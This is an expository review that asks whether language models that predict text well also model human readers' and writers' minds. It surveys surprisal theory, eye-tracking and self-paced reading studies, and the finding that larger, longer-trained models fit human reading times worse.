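# Does predicting human text well mean modeling human minds well enough to infer intent?

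## What perplexity measures and what it would mean to model a mind

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the text so far. Developers train large language models on this one task, using enormous quantities of text written by people. That text reflects what its writers believed, meant and wanted, and what they assumed their readers knew. A system that predicts it well may therefore have learned something about the writers' minds, perhaps enough to infer what a person intends. Much of the evidence comes from linguists and psychologists, who have compared the probabilities of such models with the behavior of human readers since the early 2000s. Interpreting that evidence requires understanding two measures, surprisal and perplexity, and being clear about what "modeling a mind" means.

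### Surprisal and perplexity

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a widely used textbook, starts from the fragment "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". The next word is much more likely to be "blue" or "clear" than "refrigerator". The simplest way to estimate these probabilities is to count. A bigram model, which looks only at the preceding word, divides the number of times "beautifully blue" occurs in a collection of text by the number of times "beautifully" occurs. Large models replace the counts with a neural network that takes in a long stretch of earlier text, but they still output a probability for every possible next word.

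Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A word with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and every halving of the probability adds one bit. If a model gives the words of a three-word text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the mean is 2. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of that mean, which here is 4. The model therefore did as well as one that divides its probability evenly among four words at every step, including the correct one. Both models give the whole text a probability of 1/64.

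Lower perplexity means better prediction, and crude methods can lower it a lot without plausibly modeling what the writer is thinking. Jurafsky and Martin trained three word-counting models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. A model that used only the frequency of single words had a perplexity of 962. Counting pairs of words lowered it to 170, and counting triples lowered it to 109.

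Even a predictor that had the true probabilities would have some surprisal on average, because writers could have continued most sentences in several ways. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a model's average surprisal, over a long enough text, cannot fall below the entropy of the process that produced the text. Training therefore pushes a model toward the frequencies with which writers choose one continuation over another, and the gap between its average surprisal and that entropy measures how far it is from matching them. Perplexity depends on both the model and the text. Two perplexities are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary, and a model trained on the test text will score misleadingly well.

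### Surprisal theory

People also find some words harder than others. They read predictable words, such as "stamp" in "He mailed the letter without a stamp", faster than less predictable ones and skip them more often. *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (Hale, 2001) proposed that the time a reader spends on a word is proportional to the word's surprisal. In this account, a reader partway through a sentence considers many grammatical analyses at once, and each new word rules some of them out. Ruling them out takes effort, so a word is hard to read when the analyses it eliminates had a high total probability.

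The claim now goes by the name of surprisal theory. As a formula:

difficulty of a word = *a* × [−log P(word | preceding text and context)] + *b*

Here *P* is the reader's own probability, *a* is a positive constant that converts surprisal into, say, milliseconds, and *b* is a baseline. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (Cotterell, 2026) states the theory in this form but argues that no reading times could refute it unless something else fixes *P*. Nobody can observe *P*, and *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson et al., 2026) points out that empirical studies typically substitute a language model's probabilities.

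The logarithm leads to a testable prediction that raising a word's probability from 0.05 to 0.1 should save a reader as much effort as raising it from 0.5 to 1, because both changes double the probability. Researchers still dispute whether effort grows in proportion to surprisal. Kiegeland and colleagues cite three studies in which it does, one in which it grows more slowly, and one in which it grows faster.

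Why should effort follow the logarithm of a probability at all? Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, gave an answer that matters for the question of minds, because it turns surprisal into a statement about belief. He describes understanding half a sentence as having a probability distribution over all the complete sentences it might become, each with its grammatical analysis. A new word changes the distribution, and Levy's one assumption is that difficulty equals the size of the change. He measures the size by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

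D(new‖old) = Σ new(T) × log [new(T) / old(T)]

where T runs over the possible complete structures.

For example, suppose a reader has reached "The girl saw the boy with a" and is considering three possibilities. The next word is "telescope" and the girl is looking through it (probability 3/8); the next word is "telescope" and the boy is carrying it (1/8); or the next word is "dog" (1/2). The probability of "telescope" is 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2, so its surprisal is 1 bit. When the word arrives, it rules out "dog", and the probabilities of the other two possibilities double to 3/4 and 1/4. The relative entropy is 3/4 × log₂ 2 + 1/4 × log₂ 2, which is also 1 bit. Levy's proof generalizes this. A new word rules out the structures that do not contain it and multiplies the probabilities of all the others by the same factor, one over the word's probability. The logarithm of that factor is the surprisal.

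The equivalence holds only if nothing outside the sentence changes the reader's beliefs at the same moment and the reader keeps every analysis open in parallel. If people track only a few analyses, the two quantities are only approximately equal, though Levy expects the approximation to be good because a few analyses have most of the probability in typical sentences. He also assumes that a larger change of belief takes more effort, which he defends as plausible for a brain that represents probabilities as levels of activation.

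If the 3/8 and the 1/8 in the telescope case were swapped, the reader would mostly picture the boy with the telescope, but the surprisal of "telescope" would still be 1 bit. Levy calls surprisal a causal bottleneck because any two systems that assign the same probabilities to words predict the same difficulty, whatever structures lie behind those probabilities. He considers this an advantage because the theory can be tested without settling how the mind represents grammar. But it is a limitation for anyone hoping to infer interpretation from reading times, because if surprisal theory is right, the time a person spends on "telescope" doesn't indicate who they think is holding it.

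### How researchers score the fit to human readers

Long words take longer to read than short ones, and rare words longer than common ones, whatever the context, so a fair test of a language model has to control for length and frequency. *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models for Human Real-Time Comprehension Behavior* (Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) uses what has become the usual procedure. The data are the times people spent on each word, from eye-tracking and from self-paced reading, in which a person presses a key to reveal the next word. A baseline regression predicts these times from the length and frequency of each word and of the word or words just before it, since a hard word also slows reading of the next one. A second regression adds the language model's surprisals. The score is the average gain per word in log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that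 a regression gives to the observed times), computed on data not used to fit either regression.

This gain is the model's psychometric predictive power. A positive value means that the model's probabilities carry information about human reading beyond word length and frequency. This measure is separate from perplexity, and for large models it falls as text prediction improves.

The gains are small in absolute terms. Kiegeland and colleagues applied the method to 46 people reading 12 short Wikipedia excerpts, with surprisals from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model still popular in this research. For gaze duration, the time the eyes rest on a word on first reaching it, surprisal improved the log-likelihood by between 0.0014 and 0.0021 nats (natural-log units) per observation, depending on how they divided the text into words. That makes each observed time, on average, at most about 0.2 percent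 more probable. Over tens of thousands of observations the effect is statistically significant (p < 0.001), though its size varies considerably between excerpts. Individual reading times are noisy, so we shouldn't expect a large gain. Still, a claim that one model "fits human reading better" than another compares two small improvements on a baseline, and both leave most of the variation in how long people look at words unexplained.

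### Four things that modeling a mind can mean

Suppose Maya's brother texts to ask if she could buy milk, and she replies, "There is some in the fridge." He finished it an hour ago but has forgotten.

The first and thinnest sense of modeling a mind is matching a reader's moment-to-moment expectations, which is what surprisal theory is about. Someone reading Maya's message, for example, expects "fridge" after "in the". A second sense is tracking what someone believes. Maya wrongly believes there is milk. A third is recovering what a speaker means the listener to understand, her communicative intention. Maya's sentence describes the contents of a fridge, but she means that she sees no need to go shopping. The fourth is recovering what a person wants. Maya may want to save money, or she may be waiting at home for a parcel, and her words fit either goal equally well.

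Success at one of these is not automatically evidence of success at the next. A model can give "fridge" a high probability because the word often follows "some in the", without representing who drank what. A system could register that Maya has a false belief and still miss that she is declining a request. A listener who understands that she is declining may still not know why.

Training on prediction might nonetheless lead a model to model minds in more than the first sense. If a story continues with Maya opening the fridge, the next words depend on what she expected to find there, and a model that tracks her belief will predict them better. But perplexity is an average over all words. Suppose that one word in a thousand depends on a character's belief, and that tracking the belief doubles the probability the model gives that word. The model saves one bit per thousand words, and its perplexity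 falls by about 0.07 percent. Training on trillions of words may well reward so small a saving, but researchers cannot tell from a drop in perplexity which ability produced it, so they have to test for beliefs, meanings and goals directly.

Direct tests of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others feel, want and believe, have their own difficulty, because a model can give the same answers as people without reaching them by the same kind of computation. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) argues that researchers who disagree about whether models "have" theory of mind often differ over which of the two, matching answers or matching computation, is the standard. The paper illustrates the difference with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection and reaches for its own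 head. An engineer could program a robot to pass by raising its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors register a red dot. Passing would not show that the robot recognizes itself, but neither would it make the test worthless for children.

Language models can also make similar predictions while computing them differently. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models on about 3,000 unfinished sentences for which people had supplied the missing word. The final probabilities of two of them, GPT-2 and Pythia, agreed closely (a correlation of 0.92), though the best match between any model and the human answers was moderate, at 0.45. Pythia's probabilities for the human answers built up gradually from layer to layer, whereas GPT-2's changed sharply at the last step. The paper concludes that researchers should stop treating the probabilities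 of different models as interchangeable, and that a good fit alone does not explain how people process sentences. Cotterell objects that any attempt to measure a theory at that level of abstraction would face the same complaint. He has a point if the claim is only that a model's expectations resemble a reader's, since that claim is about output. But claiming that the model forms those expectations the way a reader does requires evidence about its internal processing.

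### The reader and the writer

Language models are trained to predict what writers write, while reading-time experiments measure how readers respond. Cotterell distinguishes two probability distributions, one for the process that produced the training text and one for the reader's expectations. He argues that two decades of research rested on the unspoken assumption that a good model of the first would serve as a model of the second.

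Collections of text are a reasonable but imperfect guide to what readers expect. Sensible readers should expect what writers usually write, and some influential theories hold that people use the same mental machinery to produce and understand language. But a collection of text reflects who wrote it, when and for what purpose. A model trained on the *Wall Street Journal* assigns different probabilities to words than one trained on Reddit, and it is unclear which, if either, matches the expectations of participants in a reading experiment. Readers also have to guess where a sentence is going, which its writer already knows.

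The first sense of modeling a mind concerns the reader's expectations, but the beliefs, meanings and goals that one would hope to infer belong mostly to the writer, or to the characters in a story. How long Maya's brother looks at the word "fridge" has almost nothing to do with why she would rather stay at home. Her reason may well affect what she writes next, though, and language models learn to predict text like her next message.

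## Reading times: where better prediction stops helping

Reading times are evidence of whether a language model matches a reader's moment-to-moment expectations, which is the first and least demanding sense of modeling a mind. In experiments in English up to about 2020, the better a model predicted text, the better its surprisals accounted for the time people spent on each word. Researchers then tested larger models, trained on far more text, and found that their surprisals accounted for reading times less well than those of small models.

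### How researchers time readers

In an eye-tracking experiment, a camera records where on a page a reader looks. The eyes rest on one spot for about a quarter of a second (a fixation), then jump to another, and sometimes jump back. Software assigns each fixation to a word, and researchers choose which fixations to add up.

Suppose a reader looks at "stamp" for 200 milliseconds, shifts slightly and looks at it for another 80, goes back to "letter" for 150, returns to "stamp" for 120 and then reads on. The first fixation duration for "stamp" is 200 milliseconds. Gaze duration, which runs until the eyes first leave the word, is 280. Total reading time is 400. Go-past time runs until the eyes move beyond the word, so it includes the time back on "letter" and comes to 550. The choice of measure matters because a model can fit one well and another badly.

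In self-paced reading, each key press reveals the next word and hides the previous one, so participants cannot skip words or go back.

Two English data sets recur in this research. The Dundee Corpus contains the eye movements of 10 people reading 67 editorials, about 51,500 words, from the British newspaper *The Independent*. The Natural Stories Corpus contains self-paced reading times from 181 people for 10 stories, about 10,200 words, which its makers edited to include rare sentence structures. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) used 195,507 observations from Dundee, after excluding words that a reader never looked at and words at the edges of a line. It used 770,102 from Natural Stories, after excluding key presses under 100 milliseconds or over 3 seconds and participants who got three or fewer comprehension questions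 right. Since people tend to skip predictable words, excluding the skipped words from the eye-tracking data removes much of what readers found easiest.

### Better models, better fit

In 2018, language models were still much worse than people at guessing the next word, so it was unclear how far to trust conclusions about readers that were based on them. To address this, Goodkind and Bicknell (2018), in *Predictive power of word surprisal for reading times is a linear function*, compared models of different quality. Any trend in the results as the models improved would hint at what a model as good as a person would show.

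They trained seven models on about 0.8 billion words of news. Four counted sequences of two, three, four or five words. One was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. The last two blended the LSTM with the five-word counts. Perplexity on the Dundee texts fell from 291 for the two-word model to 73 for the better blend. Over the same range, the gain in log-likelihood from adding surprisal to the regression, summed over 289,726 gaze durations, rose from 151 to 284. A straight line through the seven points accounted for 94 percent of the variation in fit.

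The seven models are not independent tests, because they were built partly out of one another. One of them, the LSTM, also departed from the linear trend. Its perplexity was 113, far better than the five-word model's 169, but it fit the gaze durations hardly any better (231 against 228).

Wilcox and colleagues widened the comparison to more than two dozen models of four kinds. They trained the models on up to 42 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested them on three sets of reading times. Models with lower perplexity again fit the reading times better, although the trend fell just short of significance among those trained on the most text (p = 0.07). Counting models fit better than their perplexity would suggest. Among models trained on little text, counting models fit the Dundee readers better than neural networks with half the perplexity.

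They also gave each model 34 tests of grammar. In one, a model passes if it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", and a higher probability to "is" after "The key to the cabinet". Among models with equal perplexity, those with better grammar scores did not fit reading times significantly better. So even where better prediction improved the fit, a model's grasp of sentence structure seemed to add little further improvement.

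### The reversal

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2021) found an exception in Japanese. For *Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like*, they trained 111 models in English and 111 in Japanese, varying the architecture, the amount of text and the number of training updates. The usual pattern held in English, where models with lower perplexity fit reading times better (a rank correlation of −0.87 between perplexity and fit). In Japanese, this was true only of the weaker models, those with a perplexity above 400 (−0.68). Below 400, models with lower perplexity fit reading times worse (0.53). The best fit of all came from an LSTM trained on a tenth of the available text for 1,000 updates, while others were trained for 100,000.

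The Japanese dataset was small, with 6,009 observations of 218 sentences, compared with 214,955 observations in English. It also gave reading times for whole phrases, not single words. A skeptic could have attributed the result to the data or to some peculiarity of Japanese.

That became harder once the same pattern appeared in English. In an earlier paper with Christian Clark, Oh and Schuler had noticed that the largest of the four versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 fit reading times worst. The three had not tested the trend for significance, so Oh and Schuler added five models from the GPT-Neo family and eight from Meta's OPT family. The 17 models ranged from about 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to 66 billion. In each family, on both Dundee and Natural Stories, fit got strictly worse as model size increased. Five of the six trends (three families on two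 data sets) were significant, and the exception was GPT-2 on Natural Stories (p = 0.07).

Their regressions did not control for word frequency, which could matter, though the earlier GPT-2 result held when they added that control. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, controlled for both length and frequency in a test of 26 models and also found the reversal. In their results on Natural Stories, the smallest OPT model had a perplexity of 109 and a fit score of 15.5, where zero means no gain over the baseline. The OPT model with 66 billion parameters had a perplexity of 49 and a score of 7.8, and LLaMA-2, a later Meta model with 70 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 38 and a score of 4.5.

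On Dundee the decline was smaller and less steady. OPT's score fell from 15.7 to 9.1 at 13 billion parameters, then rose to 10.3 at 66 billion. All 26 models still improved significantly on the baseline in both corpora, so surprisals from large models do help predict reading times, but less than those from smaller models. The models may also have been at a disadvantage because they saw only the current sentence, whereas the human readers had read everything before it.

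### Two billion tokens

The models that fit reading times worse were larger than those in the earlier studies, but they had also been trained on far more text. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, separated the effects of model size and amount of training by using Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. Their developers published copies saved during training, so Oh and Schuler could measure each model's perplexity and fit to reading times at many points.

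Most of the models fit reading times best after 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens, which was less than 1 percent of the way through training. At that point, model size had no systematic effect on fit. The fit then declined, and by the end of training, larger models consistently fit worse than smaller ones. Large models therefore become a poor match for readers only as training continues, and they can learn more from the same text than small models can.

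In a second experiment, Oh and Schuler trained eight models no larger than the smallest Pythia. The fit to reading times again peaked at 1,000 steps for the two largest, while for some smaller ones it peaked at around 2,000 steps and then leveled off. After 10,000 steps, a model with only two layers fit best, because smaller models predicted text too poorly to match readers and larger ones had begun to predict it too well. When fit was plotted against perplexity, models of different sizes lay along one continuous curve that rose and then fell.

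The early English results fall on the rising part of that curve. Wilcox and colleagues trained on at most 42 million tokens, a fiftieth of the amount at which the Pythia models best predicted reading times. Goodkind and Bicknell used much more text, but their LSTM had only 50 hidden units.

The peak at two billion training tokens may not be a constant of human reading. Oh and Schuler again left out word frequency, and they acknowledge that including it might move the peak. The Japanese result also doesn't fit this figure well, since the best model in that study had seen only about 15 million distinct tokens of text. Both studies did find a peak followed by a decline.

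In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) adjusted trained models so that their surprisals would fit reading times better. The fit improved, but perplexity and performance on other language tasks got worse. This is stronger evidence of a trade-off than a correlation across models, because the experimenters changed the fit directly and measured the effect on prediction.

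Cotterell's distinction between the process that produces text and the reader's expectations matters in practice here. For roughly the first two billion tokens of training, getting better at predicting text also brings a model closer to readers' expectations. After that, further improvement mostly moves it away from them. A model could come to predict text better than readers do by knowing more facts or by understanding the writer better, and either would worsen its fit to reading times. Most of the proposed explanations concern rare words and names, and none requires the model to understand anyone's intentions.

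### Memorized texts and word boundaries

Many of the texts in these experiments are available online, so a large model may have memorized them during training. It would then give high probabilities to words that people found surprising, and this memorization, rather than ordinary prediction, would worsen its fit to reading times. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) checked for this in two ways in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*.

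First they searched the training data of the Pythia models and a public replica of GPT-2's training data for the texts of five English reading corpora. For each passage, they found the longest run of tokens that also occurred in the training data. Only one corpus, Provo, had passages that appeared in full in both data sets, and most of these occurred fewer than 10 times among billions of tokens. But a search for exact matches misses paraphrases, so it cannot rule out every kind of leak.

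For the second check, the researchers trained three models, with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters, on about 21 billion tokens of text that shared no run longer than 11 tokens with the five corpora. The larger models still fit reading times worse in all five. When the researchers then deliberately trained the same models on the reading texts, perplexity and fit both dropped, most of all for the larger models. Severe leakage would therefore exaggerate the reversal, but the reversal occurs without it, at least in models this small.

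A more technical doubt comes from how models split words. Many models predict pieces of words, called tokens, so researchers calculate a word's surprisal by adding up the surprisals of its tokens. In many English models, these tokens include the space before the word but not the space after it, so they don't show whether the word has ended. After "I sold the", the token "car" might be a complete word or the start of "carpet". If the model gives "car" a high probability and then gives "pet" a high probability after it, the probabilities computed for "car" and "carpet" can add up to more than one, which is impossible for a valid set of probabilities.

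Oh and colleagues corrected for this by counting the space after a word as part of the word. With that correction, larger models fit worse in all five corpora, so faulty sums of this kind did not cause the result.

Other results depend more on whether a word is counted with the space before it or the space after it. In their work on units, Kiegeland and colleagues found that surprisal from GPT-2 Small significantly improved predictions of first fixations only when the word included the space after it. Surprisal improved predictions of gaze duration and total reading time under either rule. They tested only that model, so they did not show whether the rule could change how models of different sizes rank.

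### Three Chinese corpora

The choice of reading material is a more serious rival explanation. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (October 2026), Zhu, Xu and colleagues reported a test in Mandarin Chinese, for which two earlier studies had found no reliable effect of surprisal. They trained five models from scratch, with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese web text, and saved 40 copies of each during training. They compared these with three eye-tracking corpora. In GECO-CN, 30 people read a detective novel; in HKP, 98 read news reports; and in MECO, 39 read short encyclopedia-style passages.

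Surprisal improved the prediction of reading times in all three corpora, for every model and measure. But the effect of model size depended on the corpus. The table gives the average gain in log-likelihood over the later part of training. These gains grow with the number of observations, so they can be compared along a row but not between corpora.

| Corpus and measure | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
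|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN, first fixation | 194 | 458 | 579 | 661 | 676 |
| GECO-CN, gaze duration | 990 | 1,086 | 1,206 | 1,249 | 1,322 |
| GECO-CN, total reading time | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| HKP, first fixation | 135 | 128 | 110 | 83 | 78 |
| HKP, gaze duration | 221 | 237 | 227 | 179 | 170 |
| HKP, total reading time | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| MECO, first fixation | 42 | 37 | 40 | 24 | 14 |
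| MECO, gaze duration | 99 | 82 | 81 | 54 | 28 |
| MECO, total reading time | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

For the novel, larger models fit reading times better on every measure. For the encyclopedia passages, the largest model's gains were a third or less of the smallest model's. The news reports fell in between, with the smallest model fitting first fixations best and the middle one fitting total reading time best.

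The results split the same way over the course of training. For the novel, the fit rose over the first few billion tokens and then stayed high. For the news reports, every model above 14 million parameters peaked after 0.2 to 2.5 billion tokens and then declined, much as the Pythia models had in English. The decline was steepest for the encyclopedia passages, where the largest model peaked after roughly 170 million tokens and had lost 76 to 85 percent of its gain by the end of training.

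Skimming is an unlikely explanation for why the novel differs, because people read the encyclopedia passages most slowly of all, and careless reading should weaken the effect of surprisal without changing which model does best. Zhu and colleagues had only one work of fiction, so they leave open whether genre is responsible. The novel is Agatha Christie's *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*, and its English version was among the five texts in Oh and colleagues' leakage study, where larger models fit worse. On the Chinese version, the gains for gaze duration increased with model size between 14 and 160 million parameters, roughly the range of the English models, so the story alone can't explain the Chinese result.

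The corpora also differ in how closely their word boundaries match the models'. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so the corpus and the model divide the text differently, and the researchers had to merge pieces until the boundaries agreed. Half of the resulting units in the novel needed no merging, compared with 80 percent in the news reports. It is unknown whether this affects the ranking of the models.

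The English reversal has appeared in several model families and at least five corpora, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one data set, but the Chinese results show that it is not a general law. Bigger models appeared to model readers better on the novel but worse on the encyclopedia passages, so testing only one of these texts would have been misleading.

### What instruction tuning changes

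The models discussed so far are mostly base models, trained only to predict text. Companies usually train them further to follow instructions, using examples of good answers and often human ratings. Raters reward helpful answers, and nothing in this training teaches a model to expect what an ordinary reader would. It might still bring the model closer to people, since people chose what it should imitate.

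In 2023, Kuribayashi and colleagues tested 26 models, including seven tuned models from the LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 families, each with a base model for comparison. With plain surprisal as the predictor, tuning improved the fit to reading times in 8 of 14 comparisons and worsened it in 6. It improved the fit for both Falcon models on both corpora and worsened it for the GPT-3.5 models on both.

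But tuning also tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. It doubled the perplexity of the smallest LLaMA-2 on Dundee, from 76 to 153. Among base models, a perplexity that much higher goes with a considerably better fit to reading times. Kuribayashi and colleagues drew a line through the base models to show the fit expected at each perplexity. The tuned models fell below it in 32 of 34 cases, which included two related measures of uncertainty as well as surprisal. Tuning had made these models less accurate at predicting text without a matching improvement in their fit to readers.

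The researchers also tried putting an instruction in front of each sentence, in one case explaining that they wanted to reproduce human reading times and that people predict words less well than language models do. Prompts based on "good-enough" processing, the idea that readers often settle for a rough analysis of a sentence, improved the fit to reading times, but the tuned models still did worse than small base models with no prompt. Asking a model how hard each word would be to process worked less well than using its probabilities. A model may contain plenty of information about how people read without that information affecting the probabilities it assigns to words.

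### How far the tested models are from today's

The largest models in these experiments, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, date from 2022 and 2023. Work from 2026 mostly uses older and smaller ones. Michaelov and Levy studied the Pythia family in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026). *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (September 2026) uses GPT-2 because earlier work found its smallest version the best predictor of English reading times. *The Depth of a Prediction* (November 2026), which tests whether the layer at which a network settles on a word predicts reading time, uses GPT-2, OPT and Pythia.

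Small models are a sensible choice for getting the best available estimate of a reader's expectations. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) reports that the early layers of GPT-2 and of mGPT, a multilingual model, predict first fixations and gaze durations better than surprisal, which is calculated from a model's final probabilities. Surprisal is still better for total reading time. Nobody appears to have published a reading-time test of a current frontier model, partly because researchers prefer small ones. Access is another obstacle, because the method needs the probability of each word in a text that the researcher supplies, and companies don't always provide those probabilities. Even for GPT-3.5, Kuribayashi and colleagues could not obtain the full set of next-word probabilities and had to leave out two of their three measures.

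A tuned version of GPT-3.5 had the lowest perplexity on Dundee of the 26 models that Kuribayashi and colleagues tested, but GPT-3.5 is the earliest and weakest predictor in the series of models for which OpenAI released figures in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, puts the logarithm of perplexity at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for more recent models. The series extends to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model, according to Raschka (2026) in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that the logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

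We can't extend the English trend to conclude that today's models must be very poor matches for readers. OpenAI measured perplexity on its own computer code, so its numbers can't be placed on a curve drawn from newspaper editorials and short stories. The results for the Chinese novel also show that the curve need not bend downward within the range tested. Pachocki proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' models and informing safety standards. It may serve that purpose well, since a model that predicts text better than every human reader is more capable as a result. But the same lead over human readers is a reason to doubt that the model's expectations match theirs.

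## Why the fit to reading times falls

In English, once a language model has trained on more than about two billion tokens, further improvement in predicting text usually worsens its fit to reading times. Researchers have offered four explanations. Large models may predict rare words and names better than people can. Reading times may depend mostly on how often words and short word sequences occur, while a large model's predictions depend on much more. Readers may forget context that a model retains. Finally, a large model may form human-like predictions in its inner layers and then improve on them before producing its output. This last explanation matters most for the question of minds, because it would mean that a large model contains a model of the reader even though its output fits reading times less well.

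### Rare words and names

One example in Oh and Linzen's *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) is the unfinished sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". A model that has memorized the answer might give "Tupelo" a probability of 0.9, which is a surprisal of 0.15 bits. A reader who doesn't know the answer might expect some American city and give "Tupelo" one chance in 200, which is 7.6 bits. The model's surprisal therefore predicts almost no delay at a word that will slow this reader down.

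Oh and Linzen also give a real example, a passage in which the next word was "Carrington", an astronomer's name. They compared Llama 3, a Meta model from 2024, with 41 people who had supplied the next word. The model gave high probabilities to astronomers' names, including the right one. Oh and Linzen attribute this to factual knowledge that the average person lacks. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, whereas Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. Models can also retain a passage after seeing it only a few times.

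Oh and Schuler found signs of this in the errors of their regressions. For each of 17 models, they compared the regression's predicted reading times with the actual ones. They grouped the words by part of speech, role in the sentence and whether they were part of a name, and looked for the groups in which errors grew fastest with model size. Names were at or near the top for every model family on both corpora, and other nouns and adjectives also ranked high. On such words, the largest model's average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits lower than the smallest model's, and people read them more slowly than the regressions predicted.

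On conjunctions and on verbs such as "might", by contrast, the regressions predicted reading times that were too long. A regression converts bits to milliseconds at a single rate, and because a large model's surprisals are lower overall, they need a higher rate to match the same reading times. Large and small models give conjunctions and these verbs similar surprisals, so the higher rate exaggerates the difficulty of these words. A large model's low surprisals on names can therefore worsen the fit on other words too.

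Some of the error on names may come from the associations they call up rather than from prediction. Oh and Schuler cite experiments in which people spent longer on names than on common nouns for this reason. A reader may linger on "Presley" after "Elvis" while thinking of the singer, even though the word was easy to predict.

Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, proposed a simpler description, that the fit worsens for rare words in general. They tested 25 models from four families on four English corpora and divided each corpus's words into five groups by frequency. In all four corpora, small models had the greatest advantage over large ones on the rarest fifth, where the large models' surprisals were too low.

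In the first 256 training steps, Pythia models of every size mainly learn to predict frequent words. They then learn rarer ones, which improves their fit to reading times until it peaks at step 1,000. From step 2,000 on, the larger models predict rare words better than the smaller ones do, but become worse at predicting how long people spend on those words. So a model fits reading times badly if it predicts rare words either too poorly or too well, which would explain the peak.

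This account is weakened by the fact that nobody in these studies measured what the readers knew. Oh and Linzen call the evidence observational and preliminary, and they propose recording reading times for factual sentences and then asking each participant whether the fact was familiar. The closest existing test, which they cite, is by Škrjanec and Demberg (2026), who trained models on specialist text such as biology and physics textbooks. Some of this training improved the fit to the reading times of people with the relevant expertise, but too much worsened it.

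The account may also not generalize across languages. Oh and colleagues expected it to hold in other languages for models that were large enough and sufficiently trained, but larger Chinese models fit reading times for a detective novel better than smaller ones did, even though novels contain many names.

### Short word sequences and the speed of the eyes

Roger Levy had earlier derived surprisal from changes in a reader's beliefs. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, he and James Michaelov propose that reading times mostly reflect simpler n-gram statistics, which are the frequencies of single words (unigrams), pairs (bigrams) and other short sequences. If so, models would fit reading times best when their predictions are closest to those based on these frequencies.

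Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word before moving on, but the brain takes longer to process it. The N400, an electrical response that accompanies the activation of a word in memory, occurs 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word appears. The responses researchers associate with fitting the word into the sentence come later.

Suppose a reader's eyes land on "mailed" at time zero and leave after 250 milliseconds. A jump takes up to 40 milliseconds, so they reach the next word, "letters", at 290 and leave it at 540. But the brain must begin preparing the jump away from "letters" at least 110 milliseconds in advance, at about 430. Michaelov and Levy put the latest possible moment at 450. The N400 for "mailed" is still under way then, so the time spent on "letters" can hardly depend on a finished understanding of the text up to and including "mailed". It could still depend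 on a prediction from word pairs, which requires only that the reader has recognized "mailed".

The timing doesn't rule out an influence from earlier context, which the reader has had time to absorb. Michaelov and Levy accept this, but they expect the influence to be hard to detect in ordinary, coherent prose.

Their first experiment used counts of one- to five-word sequences in six collections of text, rather than neural networks. The largest collection had trillions of tokens. They correlated the resulting surprisals with average reading times for 2,449 words of the Provo Corpus. Single words and pairs fit best, and the fit worsened with each word added beyond two. Larger collections tended to worsen the fit for sequences of three or more words, but if anything slightly improved it for single words and pairs.

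The second experiment followed ten Pythia models through training. At each saved copy, Michaelov and Levy measured how closely the model's surprisals tracked reading times and n-gram surprisals. The two measures rose and fell almost together. The third experiment added a second corpus, in which 14 people read a novel, and two more families of models. Open GPT-2 is a public replication of two sizes of GPT-2, with four usable training runs of each. Gemstone has 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters. The table shows the results for gaze duration, where a value near 1 means that the copies whose surprisals were most like the n-gram surprisals also tracked gaze duration best.

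| Models and corpus | Single words | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Provo | 0.743 | 0.993 | 0.952 |
| Pythia, novel | 0.377 | 0.967 | 0.957 |
| Open GPT-2, Provo | 0.772 | 0.989 | 0.918 |
| Open GPT-2, novel | 0.643 | 0.974 | 0.945 |
| Gemstone, Provo | 0.980 | 0.986 | 0.959 |
| Gemstone, novel | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.970 |

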